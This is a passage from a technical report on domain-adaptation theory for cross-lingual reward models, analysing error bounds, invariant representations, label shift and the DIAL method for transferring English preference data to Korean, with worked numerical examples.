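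Neither inequality contains the joint-error term $\lambda^*$, but the distance term now includes the difficulty it represented. Computing $P_T^{+-}$ requires target labels that identify the preferred answer in each Korean pair.

To see what the labels contribute, suppose the English and Korean versions of every answer have identical representations, but Korean readers prefer the opposite answer in every pair. Take one pair whose answers are 0.5 apart. Swapping them moves each by 0.5, so the distance between the ordered pairs is 1. With $K = 2$, the bound allows the sigmoid error to rise by at most 0.5. If the English margin is 1, the error rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the bound is nearly tight. But the distance between distributions of single answers, which Wu and Choudhury use in their own theorem, is zero because it ignores the labels and the answers have the same representations in both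 languages.

A developer could translate labelled English pairs into Korean and keep the labels. This would let the developer compute the ordered distance, but it assumes that readers of both languages prefer the same answers. The developer could also use those labels to measure pairwise accuracy on the translations, which is simpler and more informative than computing the bound.

The closest published result comes from research on search engines. Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, proved what they describe as the first domain-adaptation bound for ranking. Their system ranks a list of $\ell$ items at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. For a list of two, the chance of the wrong order is the sigmoid error. The bound has the familiar form

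$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \mathcal{R}_S + 4\,(L_u L_y L_g + B \ell L_h)\, W_1(\text{lists}) + \lambda^*,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss in ranking quality, $B$ is the highest possible quality, and the $L$ terms are Lipschitz constants for the quality measure, the true relevance scores, the inverse of the representation and the scoring function. The lists are unlabelled, so a developer can estimate their distance, but $\lambda^*$ returns. If $B$ and all the Lipschitz constants are 1, the factor for pairs is 12. A distance of 0.2 then adds 2.4 to an error that cannot exceed 1, and the bound is vacuous.

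The theorem applies to differences between whole lists, not single items. Two domains can contain the same items and still combine them into different lists, so matching the items does not ensure that the lists match. Xian and colleagues tested this with a model trained to rank web passages, which they adapted to news and biomedical text. The table gives NDCG@10, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top.

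| Target | No adaptation | Matching single items | Matching whole lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (Robust04) | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.571 |

Matching lists gave the best result on all three targets. On BioASQ, matching single items did significantly worse than not adapting the model. For reward models, a prompt with both its answers is the equivalent of a list, so this is some evidence against comparing languages one answer at a time. But the experiment changed the subject matter, not the language.

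### Displacements shared by both answers

So far, any movement of the representations has counted as a possible source of error. But suppose every Korean vector equals the vector of its English translation plus a fixed vector $c$. With a linear score, the Korean margin is

$$w\cdot\big(\phi(A) + c\big) - w\cdot\big(\phi(B) + c\big) = w \cdot \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big),$$

which is the English margin. The displacement cancels, whatever its size.

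Let $w = (1, 0.5)$, and let the English messages to the professor have vectors $A = (1.5, 1)$ and $B = (0.5, 0)$. Their scores are 2.0 and 0.5. If the Korean versions have the same vectors plus $c = (-4, 3)$, they score −0.5 and −2.0. The language offset of −2.5 lowers both scores equally, so the margin is still 1.5. If the margin is unchanged for every pair and the preferences are the same in both languages, pairwise accuracy is also the same.

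A developer who judged transfer by the usual divergences would expect it to fail, although the true change in sigmoid error is zero. The displacement has length 5, so the Wasserstein distance is 5 between single answers and 10 between ordered pairs. Here $K$ is the length of $w$, about 1.12, so the ordered-pair bound allows the sigmoid error to rise by 2.8. If the vectors within each language lie much closer together than 5, a simple classifier can also distinguish the languages without error, so the estimated H-divergence reaches its maximum of 2.

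For linear scores, the sigmoid error depends only on the difference $\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)$, so the proof also works with the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of these differences. This distance is never larger than the distance between ordered pairs, and it is zero in the example. Computing it still requires target labels, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the difference.

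The displacement can even vary from prompt to prompt, as long as both answers to a prompt share it, because the Bradley–Terry model is unaffected by any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt (*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, 2026).

Coverage behaves in the same way. Both answers in a typical training pair are in one language, so their difference has almost no component along a direction that only separates English from Korean. The training pairs therefore do not determine the weight in that direction, and the offset between languages is more or less arbitrary. This does not affect how the reward model ranks two Korean answers, because they do not differ in that direction either. Zhu and colleagues give an example with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), where comparing the two answers gives no information about the first weight, which is not needed to rank them.

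The cancellation has limits:

- The displacement must be the same for both answers. If one Korean answer slips into English, it may move less than the other, and the margin changes by $w \cdot (c_A - c_B)$.
- It must be constant in the vector that the final linear layer reads. A constant displacement in the middle of the network passes through nonlinear layers, which can turn it into different displacements for different answers.
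- It only protects comparisons between answers to the same prompt in the same language. A filter that keeps every answer scoring above zero would keep both English messages in the example and discard both Korean ones.

### Reward shift during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates another shift, because the language model's answers change while it trains. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the effect of this shift. The full bound also covers the errors from using a limited sample of prompts and answers and from clipping the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

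Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers used to train the reward model, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the language model now produces. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the average learned reward differs from the average true reward under $D_\theta$ by at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},$$

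where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The first factor is the root mean square of the density ratio $D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$ under the training distribution. It comes from importance weighting followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The factor is small for a modest shift. It is 1.41 when the share of code prompts rises from 10 to 40 percent, as in the importance-weighting example, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 would misjudge the average reward by at most 0.14. If Korean makes up 2.1 percent of the training data, as in NVIDIA's dataset, and all of the current text, the factor is 6.9 and the limit on the error is 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues also split the factor into one part for prompts and one for answers. If the training data contain no Korean, the density ratio does not exist and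 the theorem does not apply. In that case, a switch to Korean prompts makes the prompt part infinite even if the language model has not changed.

Applying this to preference data raises two further problems. First, $L_{\text{train}}$ compares learned rewards with true rewards, which preference pairs do not reveal, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Second, squared error penalizes harmless offsets. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a small squared error in single scores limits how often pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The converse does not hold. A reward model that scores every Korean answer 0.3 too low has a squared error of 0.09 on Korean and may still rank every pair correctly. In reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, such an offset lowers the average reward of every language model equally, so it does not change which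 one is best.

### Borrowing comparisons from another language

A developer who has some Korean comparisons needs to know whether adding English ones improves on using the Korean ones alone. *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) studies a similar problem in consumer research. People compare a fixed set of objects, such as hotels, on a primary attribute, such as overall satisfaction, and on secondary ones, such as price or service. In our case, the objects could be answers that exist in both languages, with Korean preferences as the primary attribute and English preferences as a secondary one.

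The method fits one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled comparisons and then corrects its scores using the primary data, with a penalty on large corrections. For a suitably strong penalty, the bound on the largest error in any object's score has a smaller order than the bound from primary data alone if

$$D + a\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{Mp\,(n_0 + n_S)}} \;\ll\; b\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{Mp\,n_0}}.$$

$M$ is the number of objects, and $p$ is the probability that a given pair of objects is compared. Each compared pair has $n_0$ primary and $n_S$ borrowed comparisons. The factors $a$ and $b$ grow with the range of the pooled and primary scores, and $D$ is the largest gap between an object's pooled score and its true primary score.

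More English data shrink the second term on the left but not $D$. Suppose the error from Korean comparisons alone is about 0.3, and the developer adds eight English comparisons for every Korean one. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the sampling term falls to 0.1, and the English data improve the bound if $D$ is below 0.2. If more Korean data had already reduced the Korean-only error to 0.15, the same ratio would help only if $D$ were below 0.1. English data are therefore most useful when Korean labels are scarce, and as Korean labels accumulate, a fixed disagreement between the languages eventually outweighs the benefit.

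The simulations by Hermes and colleagues fit this pattern. One case had 20 objects, 500 comparisons per attribute and 20 secondary attributes, with the useful ones very close to the primary. Borrowing from these reduced the average error from 0.36 to 0.14. In another case, with 10 objects, 1,500 comparisons per attribute and larger differences, borrowing from the attributes designated as useful raised the error from 0.12 to 0.14, and pooling all the attributes without screening raised it to 0.29.

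The theorem also assumes that a single Bradley–Terry model can describe the pooled preferences exactly. Averages of different Bradley–Terry models generally don't satisfy this condition, but the method still worked in simulations that did not impose it. The larger obstacle for reward models is that the theorem concerns estimating a separate score for each object in a fixed set, so it does not cover answers that nobody has compared, which are the ones a reward model has to score. It also requires some primary comparisons, so it doesn't apply if a developer has no Korean labels.

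### Other recent bounds

Several other results from 2025 and 2026 concern reward models or the training that uses them, but most assume the data distribution stays the same.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a linear score. It bounds the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned score, and the bound is tighter when people's preferences are clear. Ignoring constants, a mean squared error of 0.001 in the learned rewards limits the loss to about 0.1 with no assumption about clarity, and to about 0.001 in the limit of very clear preferences. This could matter across languages, because the labels in the multilingual part of NVIDIA's dataset cluster near ties. The required sample size is a serious problem. For an input of 100 numbers and a true reward with smoothness 1, halving the bound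 takes about $2^{102}$ times as many pairs, even in the most favourable case.

*VRM* (2026) introduces a reward model that first infers which criteria matter for a prompt and how well each answer meets them. Its bound adds a complexity term to the ranking error on the training pairs. According to the paper, the bound should be tight for large samples, but the complexity measure is a sum over all training pairs. If each pair contributes 0.5 on average, the term approaches 0.5 as the dataset grows, which adds 50 percentage points to the training error. The bound can tighten only if the average contribution per pair falls as the dataset grows.

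*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model's shortfall in reward shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, if the prompts cover the representation space increasingly well as $n$ grows. The analysis assumes access to the true reward, so it leaves out reward-model error, which could grow in another language.

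*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) allows the distribution to change. It gives one error bound for training without a shift and another for training with importance weights. Those weights can correct for gradual changes in a language model's answers, but they require the old and new distributions to overlap, and English and Korean text hardly overlap.

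None of these four papers analyses a change of language. A bound for moving from English to Korean would have to allow for Korean text with no counterpart in the English data, ignore shifts that affect both answers equally, and state how closely Korean preferences must follow English ones. For linear scores, the bound on ordered differences meets the first two requirements, but it includes the third only as part of a distance term that can't be computed without Korean labels.

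## Do invariant representations guarantee transfer?

The divergence between English and Korean text is at its maximum because a network can easily tell the two scripts apart. One remedy is to compute scores from an invariant representation, whose vectors have the same distribution for English and Korean inputs. The HΔH-divergence and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors are then both zero. If the reward model's English error is also small, two of the three terms in the Ben-David bound are small. The final layer receives only the vector, so intuitively a rule that works on English vectors should also work on Korean vectors with the same distribution.

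Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 that invariant representations do not guarantee transfer. In their counterexample, the representation is perfectly invariant and the source error is zero, but the target error is 100 percent. The bound still holds because the representation increases the joint-error term $\lambda^*$ enough to account for all of the target error.

$\lambda^*$ depends on the representation, because the representation limits which models are available. If it maps two inputs to the same vector, no scoring rule can separate them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proves that passing inputs through a representation can lower the divergence but never raise it, and can raise $\lambda^*$ but never lower it. Bouvier and colleagues summarize this as "invariance hurts adaptability". Adaptation methods still often treat $\lambda^*$ as a constant and minimize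 the other two terms, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) criticized in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

### The folding counterexample

In the example from Zhao and colleagues, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The right labels are

$$f_S(x) = 1 \text{ if } x > -\tfrac12, \qquad f_T(x) = 1 \text{ if } x < \tfrac32,$$

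and 0 otherwise. A model that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either domain. If the class contains this model, $\lambda^*$ is 0.

The representation $g$ adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the source label is now 1 above ½, while the target label is 1 below ½. Whatever a model outputs at a point $z$, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Adding up over all points gives

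$$\varepsilon_S(h \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(h \circ g) = \int_0^1 1\, dz = 1$$

for every model $h$, so $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1. A model with a source error of 10 percent has a target error of 90 percent, and further training on the source makes the target error worse.

In a two-language version of this example, the source inputs are English messages to a professor and the target inputs are Korean ones. Within each language, the numbers rank messages from most formal to most direct. Suppose, as a caricature, that English readers accept only the more direct half and Korean readers only the more formal half. One rule can satisfy both groups as long as the language can be identified from the number. After folding, equally formal messages in the two languages have the same representation, so any rule that matches one group's judgments contradicts the other's.

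The same numbers also fit a case where the readers agree. Suppose the Korean inputs are ordered the other way, from the most direct message at 1 to the most formal at 2, and both groups accept the direct half. The representation $g$ then places direct Korean messages on top of formal English ones, and the summed error is again 1. This time the representation causes the error, because the map $z = 2 - x$ for Korean inputs would have lined up the messages correctly and kept $\lambda^*$ at 0. Both maps spread the Korean inputs evenly between 0 and 1, so both give perfect invariance, and a developer can't tell from unlabelled text which one is right.

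### Two invariant features

*Support and Invertibility* gives an example where training can fail to find the right invariant representation even when one exists. Each input has two features, and only the second determines the label. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

Let the first feature be an answer's length and the second its correctness. Half the answers in each language are correct. In the English data, correct answers are short and incorrect ones are long, while in the Korean data the reverse is true. Readers of both languages want correct answers, so this is covariate shift.

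| Feature kept | Same distribution in both languages? | English error | Korean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Length | Yes | 0% | 100% |

Length and correctness both score zero on English error plus a divergence, so minimizing that sum doesn't favor correctness. The unlabelled Korean answers don't settle the choice, because they show only that the two features are related differently in Korean. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends training for invariance when some representation keeps the label information and discards irrelevant domain information. Correctness is such a representation here, so the existence of one doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

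Real data are less extreme, but a reward model could plausibly learn a mixture of correctness and length from English preferences. If correctness and length are less strongly linked in Korean, matching the distributions does not remove the model's dependence on length.

The same paper derives a bound on target error with three terms: a weighted source error, a penalty for target representations that the source rarely produces, and a term for discarded information that matters more in the target than in the source. A developer can estimate the first two without target labels, but not the third. In the example, keeping only length makes the first two terms 0 and the third 1. The third term is 0 if the representation is invertible, meaning that it never maps two inputs to the same representation, but then English and Korean overlap no more than they do in the original text.

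### What else has to match

To rule out such failures, Zhao and colleagues replace $\lambda^*$ with a direct comparison of the right labels in the two domains. Let $f_S(z)$ be the probability that an input with representation $z$ has label 1 in the source, and $f_T(z)$ the same probability in the target. Their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}(S,T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\},$$

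where $d_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}$ is a divergence based on disagreements between models, which for models that output 0 or 1 is half the HΔH-divergence. The last term measures conditional shift in the representation. In the folded example it is 1, so for a model with no source error the bound is 100 percent, which is exactly the target error.

The proof applies the divergence to pairs of $h$ and a labelling function, so it requires the class to contain $f_S$ and $f_T$. The published theorem omits this condition, and the inequality can fail without it. Suppose the class contains only constant functions, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the same function, which is 0 throughout the source and 1 throughout the target. The model that always outputs 0 then has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, although the other two terms in the bound are 0.

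Under exact invariance, the condition is unnecessary, and the target error is at most the source error plus the average difference between $f_S$ and $f_T$. For example, if an English-trained reward model misranks 10 percent of English pairs, and the preferred answer differs between English and Korean for 8 percent of representations, the model misranks at most 18 percent of Korean pairs. If each representation has exactly one correct label in each language, better training can't reduce the sum of the two error rates below 8 percent, because any rule is wrong in one of the languages wherever their labels differ.

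If English and Korean annotators disagree among themselves in the same way, then $f_S = f_T$ and the last term is 0. So this bound, like the discrepancy bound, counts shared label noise only once. As before, though, estimating $f_T$ requires Korean labels.

The last term can be nonzero even when covariate shift holds for the original text, because $f_T(z)$ is the average label of all Korean inputs with the representation $z$, while $f_S(z)$ is the average label of the English inputs with that representation. These averages can differ even though no string has two labels, as in the example of length and correctness.

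### Different shares of good answers

Invariance also forces errors when the two languages have different proportions of good answers, which is label shift. Suppose a reward model grades single answers as good or bad, for instance to filter training data, and that 80 percent of the English answers and 40 percent of the Korean ones are good. If the representation is invariant, the model must call the same share of answers good in both languages. Call this share $q$. The English error is at least $|0.8 - q|$ and the Korean error at least $|0.4 - q|$, so

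$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |0.8 - q| + |0.4 - q| \ge 0.40.$$

At least one language therefore has an error of 20 percent or more, whatever the network or the amount of data. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved the general result for predictors that must give two groups of people positive outcomes at the same rate. The two groups' errors add up to at least the difference between their true rates.

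The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues published for domain adaptation is much weaker. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance between the label distributions is at least as large as the distance between the representations, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{representations})\Big)^2.$$

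For shares of 80 and 40 percent, the label distance is about 0.353. With an invariant representation, the formula gives a minimum summed error of 0.062, less than a sixth of the 0.40 that direct counting gives. The formula's minimum is lower because its proof uses several inequalities, each of which loses some precision. Direct counting also handles approximate invariance easily. If the shares that the model calls good may differ by up to 0.1 between languages, the minimum from direct counting falls to 0.30.

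Using a separate network for each language doesn't help, because the argument only requires that the two sets of representations have the same distribution. Accuracy and invariance themselves conflict, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) describes this trade-off with information theory. If English and Korean answers are equally common in the example, knowing whether an answer is good provides about 0.12 bits of information about its language, so a representation that supports perfect grading must contain at least that much information about the language.

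The failure case in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is of the same kind. Half of the source inputs are positive, compared with nine tenths of the target inputs, and nothing else differs. Ordinary training on the source would produce a classifier that also works on the target, but enforcing invariance lowers its target accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues state that this accuracy is then at most 20 percent, which doesn't follow from their assumptions. With an invariant representation, a classifier that is perfect on the source calls half of the inputs in each domain positive, so it must misclassify at least 40 percent of the target inputs. Its target accuracy is therefore at most 60 percent, which is still a serious loss.

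For preference pairs, however, there is no label shift if the two answers appear in random order, because people then prefer the first one in half the pairs in every language. Both lower bounds are therefore 0, but the error can still be large. The folded example also has labels split 50/50 in both domains, and its summed error is 1. Zhao and colleagues mention this case as a sign that their bound can be loose.

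The same invariant representation can give perfect rankings but poor grades. Suppose the representation is an answer's quality percentile within its own language. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both languages, and the better answer always has the higher percentile, so pairwise accuracy is 100 percent in each. But good English answers start at the 20th percentile and good Korean ones at the 60th. A filter with its threshold at the 20th percentile makes no mistakes in English but wrongly keeps 40 percent of the Korean answers, so its summed error equals the minimum of 0.40.

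### Tests on images of digits

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory on three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which shows house numbers from street photographs. The proportions of the ten digits differ between collections. The researchers used a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), in which one classifier predicts the digit and another predicts the collection. Training adjusts the representation the classifiers share to make the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

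On four source-target combinations, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The researchers then made the digit proportions differ more between source and target. In one test, they removed 70 percent of the MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4 and left USPS intact. In another, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70 percent of the zeros from the source. The later decline in target accuracy was stronger in both tests.

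The early rise probably reflects both ordinary learning of the digits and a benefit from invariance. The decline fits the theory better than it fits simple overtraining, because it grew with the difference in proportions. But the decline doesn't test the theorem directly, since the network's representations were not exactly invariant.

*Support and Invertibility* reports a more controlled test. The source was all of MNIST, and the target was MNIST with more and more digits removed. The source contained every kind of image in the target, so ordinary training should have worked well. The adversarial network got steadily worse as more digits were removed. In a second version, the target images were digits laid over photographs. Adversarial training helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed, it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

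The team also froze the adversarial representation and fitted a new final classifier with target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained fully on target labels, so the representation still contained the information needed to classify target digits, but the source-trained classifier used it wrongly. If reward models fail in the same way, refitting only the final layer with some Korean labels could recover much of the lost accuracy.

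### Different content in different languages

Languages can differ in more than label proportions. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) studies systems that translate many languages through one shared representation. Even if a perfect translator exists, the English translations in the French and Nepali training data may have different distributions. If they do, a system with an invariant representation can't match both sets of correct translations, because its outputs have the same distribution for both source languages.

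The theorem measures the difference between the English sentences with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the French set consists of news, and the Nepali set is half the same kind of news and half software manuals, the distance is 0.5. The translation error rates for French and Nepali then add up to at least 0.5. If the representations are only approximately invariant, with a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ between them, this minimum falls by $\epsilon$.

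A similar limit applies to reward models. Suppose 10 percent of English prompts and 40 percent of Korean prompts concern code. By the same counting as for good and bad answers, any classifier that tries to detect code from an invariant representation has error rates on the two languages that sum to at least 0.30. A reward model that should judge code and conversation by different standards would therefore sometimes apply the wrong one. How much this hurts its ranking depends on how much the standards differ.

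The translation paper offers two ways to avoid the lower bound. The first is to give the decoder the original sentence as well as the invariant representation. The second is to assume that sentences in all languages express meanings drawn from one common distribution. Under this assumption, the total variation distance is zero, and so is the lower bound.

Under the shared-meaning assumption, if every language has an invertible map to the common space of meanings, training on enough language pairs to connect all the languages is sufficient to translate between any two of them. For 100 languages, 99 of the 4,950 pairs can be enough. The error on an unseen pair is at most $2\rho^2$ times the sum of the errors along the path of training pairs that connects the two languages, where $\rho$ limits how sharply the maps can change. With $\rho = 1$ and squared errors of 0.01 between Finnish and English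 and 0.02 between English and Korean, the squared error between Finnish and Korean is at most 0.06.

Translating English preference data into Korean comes close to satisfying the shared-meaning assumption, because the prompts and answers keep the same content. Prompts written by Korean users might not satisfy it. Even when the content is the same, English and Korean readers may prefer different answers, so a guarantee for reward models needs a separate term for differences in preference.

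### A guarantee for translated pairs

For translated pairs, there is a simple guarantee that doesn't require invariance. Let $r(y)$ be the score of an English answer and $r(y')$ the score of its Korean translation, each for the corresponding prompt. Suppose that for every answer,

$$|r(y') - r(y) - c| \le \delta.$$

The constant $c$ is the language offset, which cancels within each pair and may differ between prompts. What remains is an irregular change of at most $\delta$ per answer. In the worst case the preferred answer's score falls by $\delta$ and the rejected answer's rises by $\delta$, so translation reduces the margin by at most $2\delta$. The Korean ranking error therefore satisfies

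$$\varepsilon_T \le P_S(\text{margin} \le 2\delta) + P(\text{preferred answer changes}).$$

The first term covers every misranked Korean pair whose preferred answer stays the same. Such a pair has a zero or negative Korean margin, so its English margin is at most $2\delta$. These pairs include those that the model already misranks in English.

The two messages to the professor have English scores of 2.0 and 0.5. If the offset is −2.5, their Korean scores should be −0.5 and −2.0. Suppose they are actually −0.7 and −1.8, so $\delta$ is 0.2. The margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1, but the ranking stays the same. If the English margin had been 0.3, the same changes would have reversed the ranking.

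Suppose that, over a whole dataset, $\delta$ is 0.3, the reward model misranks 10 percent of English pairs, another 9 percent have margins between 0 and 0.6, and the preferred answer changes in 5 percent. The Korean ranking error is then at most 24 percent. The Ben-David bound for the same model could exceed 100 percent, because its divergence term is affected by the offset.

A developer can measure most of this without Korean preference labels. English labels give the margins, and scoring the translations gives $c$ and $\delta$. If the scores of a few answers change much more than the rest, it is better to choose a smaller $\delta$ and add the share of pairs containing such an answer to the bound. Measuring the share of changed preferences requires Korean readers. If they judge 300 randomly chosen translated pairs, the measured share is within about 8 percentage points of the true share,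 with 95 percent confidence.

Once a developer has translated and scored all the pairs, a tighter bound is the share of translations that the reward model ranks against the English label, plus the share in which the preferred answer changes. The margin bound is more useful when the developer has translated only a small sample and wants to know what its score changes imply for a large English dataset. The margin bound also separates errors that a better network could reduce from those it could not. If the preferred answer changes and the English margin exceeds $2\delta$, the reward model will misrank the Korean pair. Larger English margins therefore make more of these errors certain.

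The guarantee covers only translated pairs. Korean prompts about Korean law, or answers in a style missing from the English data, may have no English counterpart with a known margin. Poor translation can also damage the preferred answer, which counts as a change in preference even if English and Korean readers have the same tastes.

### Transfer without invariance

The translated-pair bound allows the two languages to remain completely distinguishable, and experiments on images show that this can happen in practice. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image and different representations to unrelated images. They pretrained on unlabelled images from both domains, then trained a classifier on labelled source images. On several benchmarks, target accuracy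 was comparable to or better than that of strong adaptation methods, including adversarial ones.

Yet the contrastive representations were not invariant. On DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs and sketches, a classifier could identify an image's domain from them with an error of about 8 percent, compared with 14 percent for representations from adversarial training. Distinguishing two domains in the contrastive representation was about as easy as distinguishing two kinds of object.

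A small example in the paper explains how this can work. There are four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Altering an image, for instance by cropping it or removing its colours, can make it resemble one of the others. Let $\rho$ be the probability that two altered copies of one image end up as the same object in the same style, $\alpha$ the same object in different styles, $\beta$ different objects in the same style, and $\gamma$ different objects in different styles. Training on these probabilities can learn three informative patterns, and it favours those with the largest strengths:

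| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| Clocks against butterflies | $\rho + \alpha - \beta - \gamma$ |
| Sketches against photos | $\rho + \beta - \alpha - \gamma$ |
| Clock sketches and butterfly photos against the other two | $\rho + \gamma - \alpha - \beta$ |

The third pattern would be harmful, because a classifier that learned it from sketches would label every photographed clock a butterfly. This pattern is the weakest whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$, meaning that altered copies differ in both object and style less often than in only the object or only the style. If the representation has room for only the first two patterns and a constant, it keeps object and style in separate directions. A classifier trained on sketches then learns the object direction, which also works for photographs.

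Shen and colleagues estimated such probabilities on real images and found that their ratios explained 78 percent of the variation in target accuracy on DomainNet. When they chose pretraining images to make the ratios less favourable, accuracy fell by 4 to 16 percent compared with random subsets of the same size. These results support their explanation, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which learn from text by predicting words. If a reward model had separate directions for quality and language, both Korean answers would be shifted equally along the language direction, which is the property that matters for ranking.

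Bouvier and colleagues found a related pattern when they used labels from both domains to train a network to minimize its combined error on two sets of office-object images. The network formed a clear cluster for each kind of object, but source and target images remained separate within the clusters. The network did not need invariance to do well in both domains.

### When matching can still help

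Matching distributions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer, but it can still help, as it does with the digits over photographs. *Support and Invertibility* cites earlier results in which training on plain digits alone gave more than 55 percent accuracy on these images. Adding unlabelled target images and training for invariance raised accuracy above 80 percent, compared with more than 95 percent for training with target labels. Removing information about the domain does little harm here because the background photograph is irrelevant to the digit and both collections have the same proportions of digits.

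When the proportions differ, a developer can try to match the representations within each label. This relies on an assumption that Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call generalized label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. Good English answers must have the same distribution of representations as good Korean ones, and likewise for bad answers. If this holds, the classifier's errors in the two domains sum to at most twice its source error rate on good answers or on bad answers, whichever is higher. With 10 percent error on each, the sum is at most 0.20. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimum of 0.40, because the overall distributions of representations can now differ.

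The method estimates the proportions without target labels. Suppose a classifier labels 90 percent of good English answers and 10 percent of bad ones as good. If it labels 42 percent of Korean answers as good, the true share $p$ satisfies $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.42$, so $p$ is 40 percent. If 80 percent of English answers are good, training gives good English answers a weight of 0.5 and bad ones a weight of 3, then matches the weighted English representations to the Korean ones. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues added such weights to three existing adaptation methods, accuracy improved, and the gains were by far the largest where the label proportions differed most.

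But the estimate is valid only if the assumption holds, and a complete swap of good and bad answers can go undetected by every check that uses unlabelled text. Suppose a classifier is perfect in English, but the representation places good Korean answers where bad English ones lie, and bad Korean answers where good English ones lie. If 40 percent of Korean answers are good, the classifier labels the other 60 percent good. The method then estimates that 60 percent are good and reweights the English data accordingly, so the two distributions match exactly even though the classifier is wrong about every Korean answer.

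Matching the distributions of representations within each label can also be too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a case where labels are noisy and only the input distribution changes between domains. They argue that for almost every pair of input distributions, no useful representation can match within each label, even though the same rule is correct in both domains. They propose looking for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. This lets the distributions differ but requires labels from at least two domains, so it does not help a developer whose labels are all in English.

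Matching representations seems most likely to help a reward model when prompts cover similar topics in both languages, answers are of similar quality, and readers mostly agree on which answers are better. It must also align good answers in one language with good answers in the other. Translations can do this if training brings each answer close to its own translation, because swapping good and bad answers would then increase the training loss. Twenty labelled Korean pairs would be enough to expose a complete swap, but detecting disagreement on 5 percent of pairs would take several hundred.

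## Does training a reward model to ignore language make it more accurate?

A developer can explicitly train a reward model to produce matching representations. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), does this using preference labels from the source but only unlabelled prompts and answers from the target. In their tests on Reddit questions, DIAL raised average accuracy across three languages from 62.1 to 66.1 percent. These language experiments treated the English preferences as correct in every language. Their supporting theorem is false as stated, so the evidence for DIAL is experimental.

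### How DIAL works

DIAL replaces a language model's next-word prediction layer with two small networks, called heads, that take the same vector as input. The reward head is a linear layer that computes the score. The critic head also outputs one number, which is used to estimate how far apart the source and target vectors are.

The critic relies on a second definition of the Wasserstein distance. For any 1-Lipschitz function $d$, the average of $d$ over the source minus its average over the target is at most $W_1$, and the best such function reaches it:

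$$W_1(S,T) = \max_{d \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \big(\mathbb{E}_S[d] - \mathbb{E}_T[d]\big).$$

If every English vector lies at 0 on a line and every Korean vector at 3, the function $d(z) = -z$ averages 0 over the English vectors and −3 over the Korean ones. The difference is 3, the distance each point has to move.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of four labelled source examples and four unlabelled target examples.
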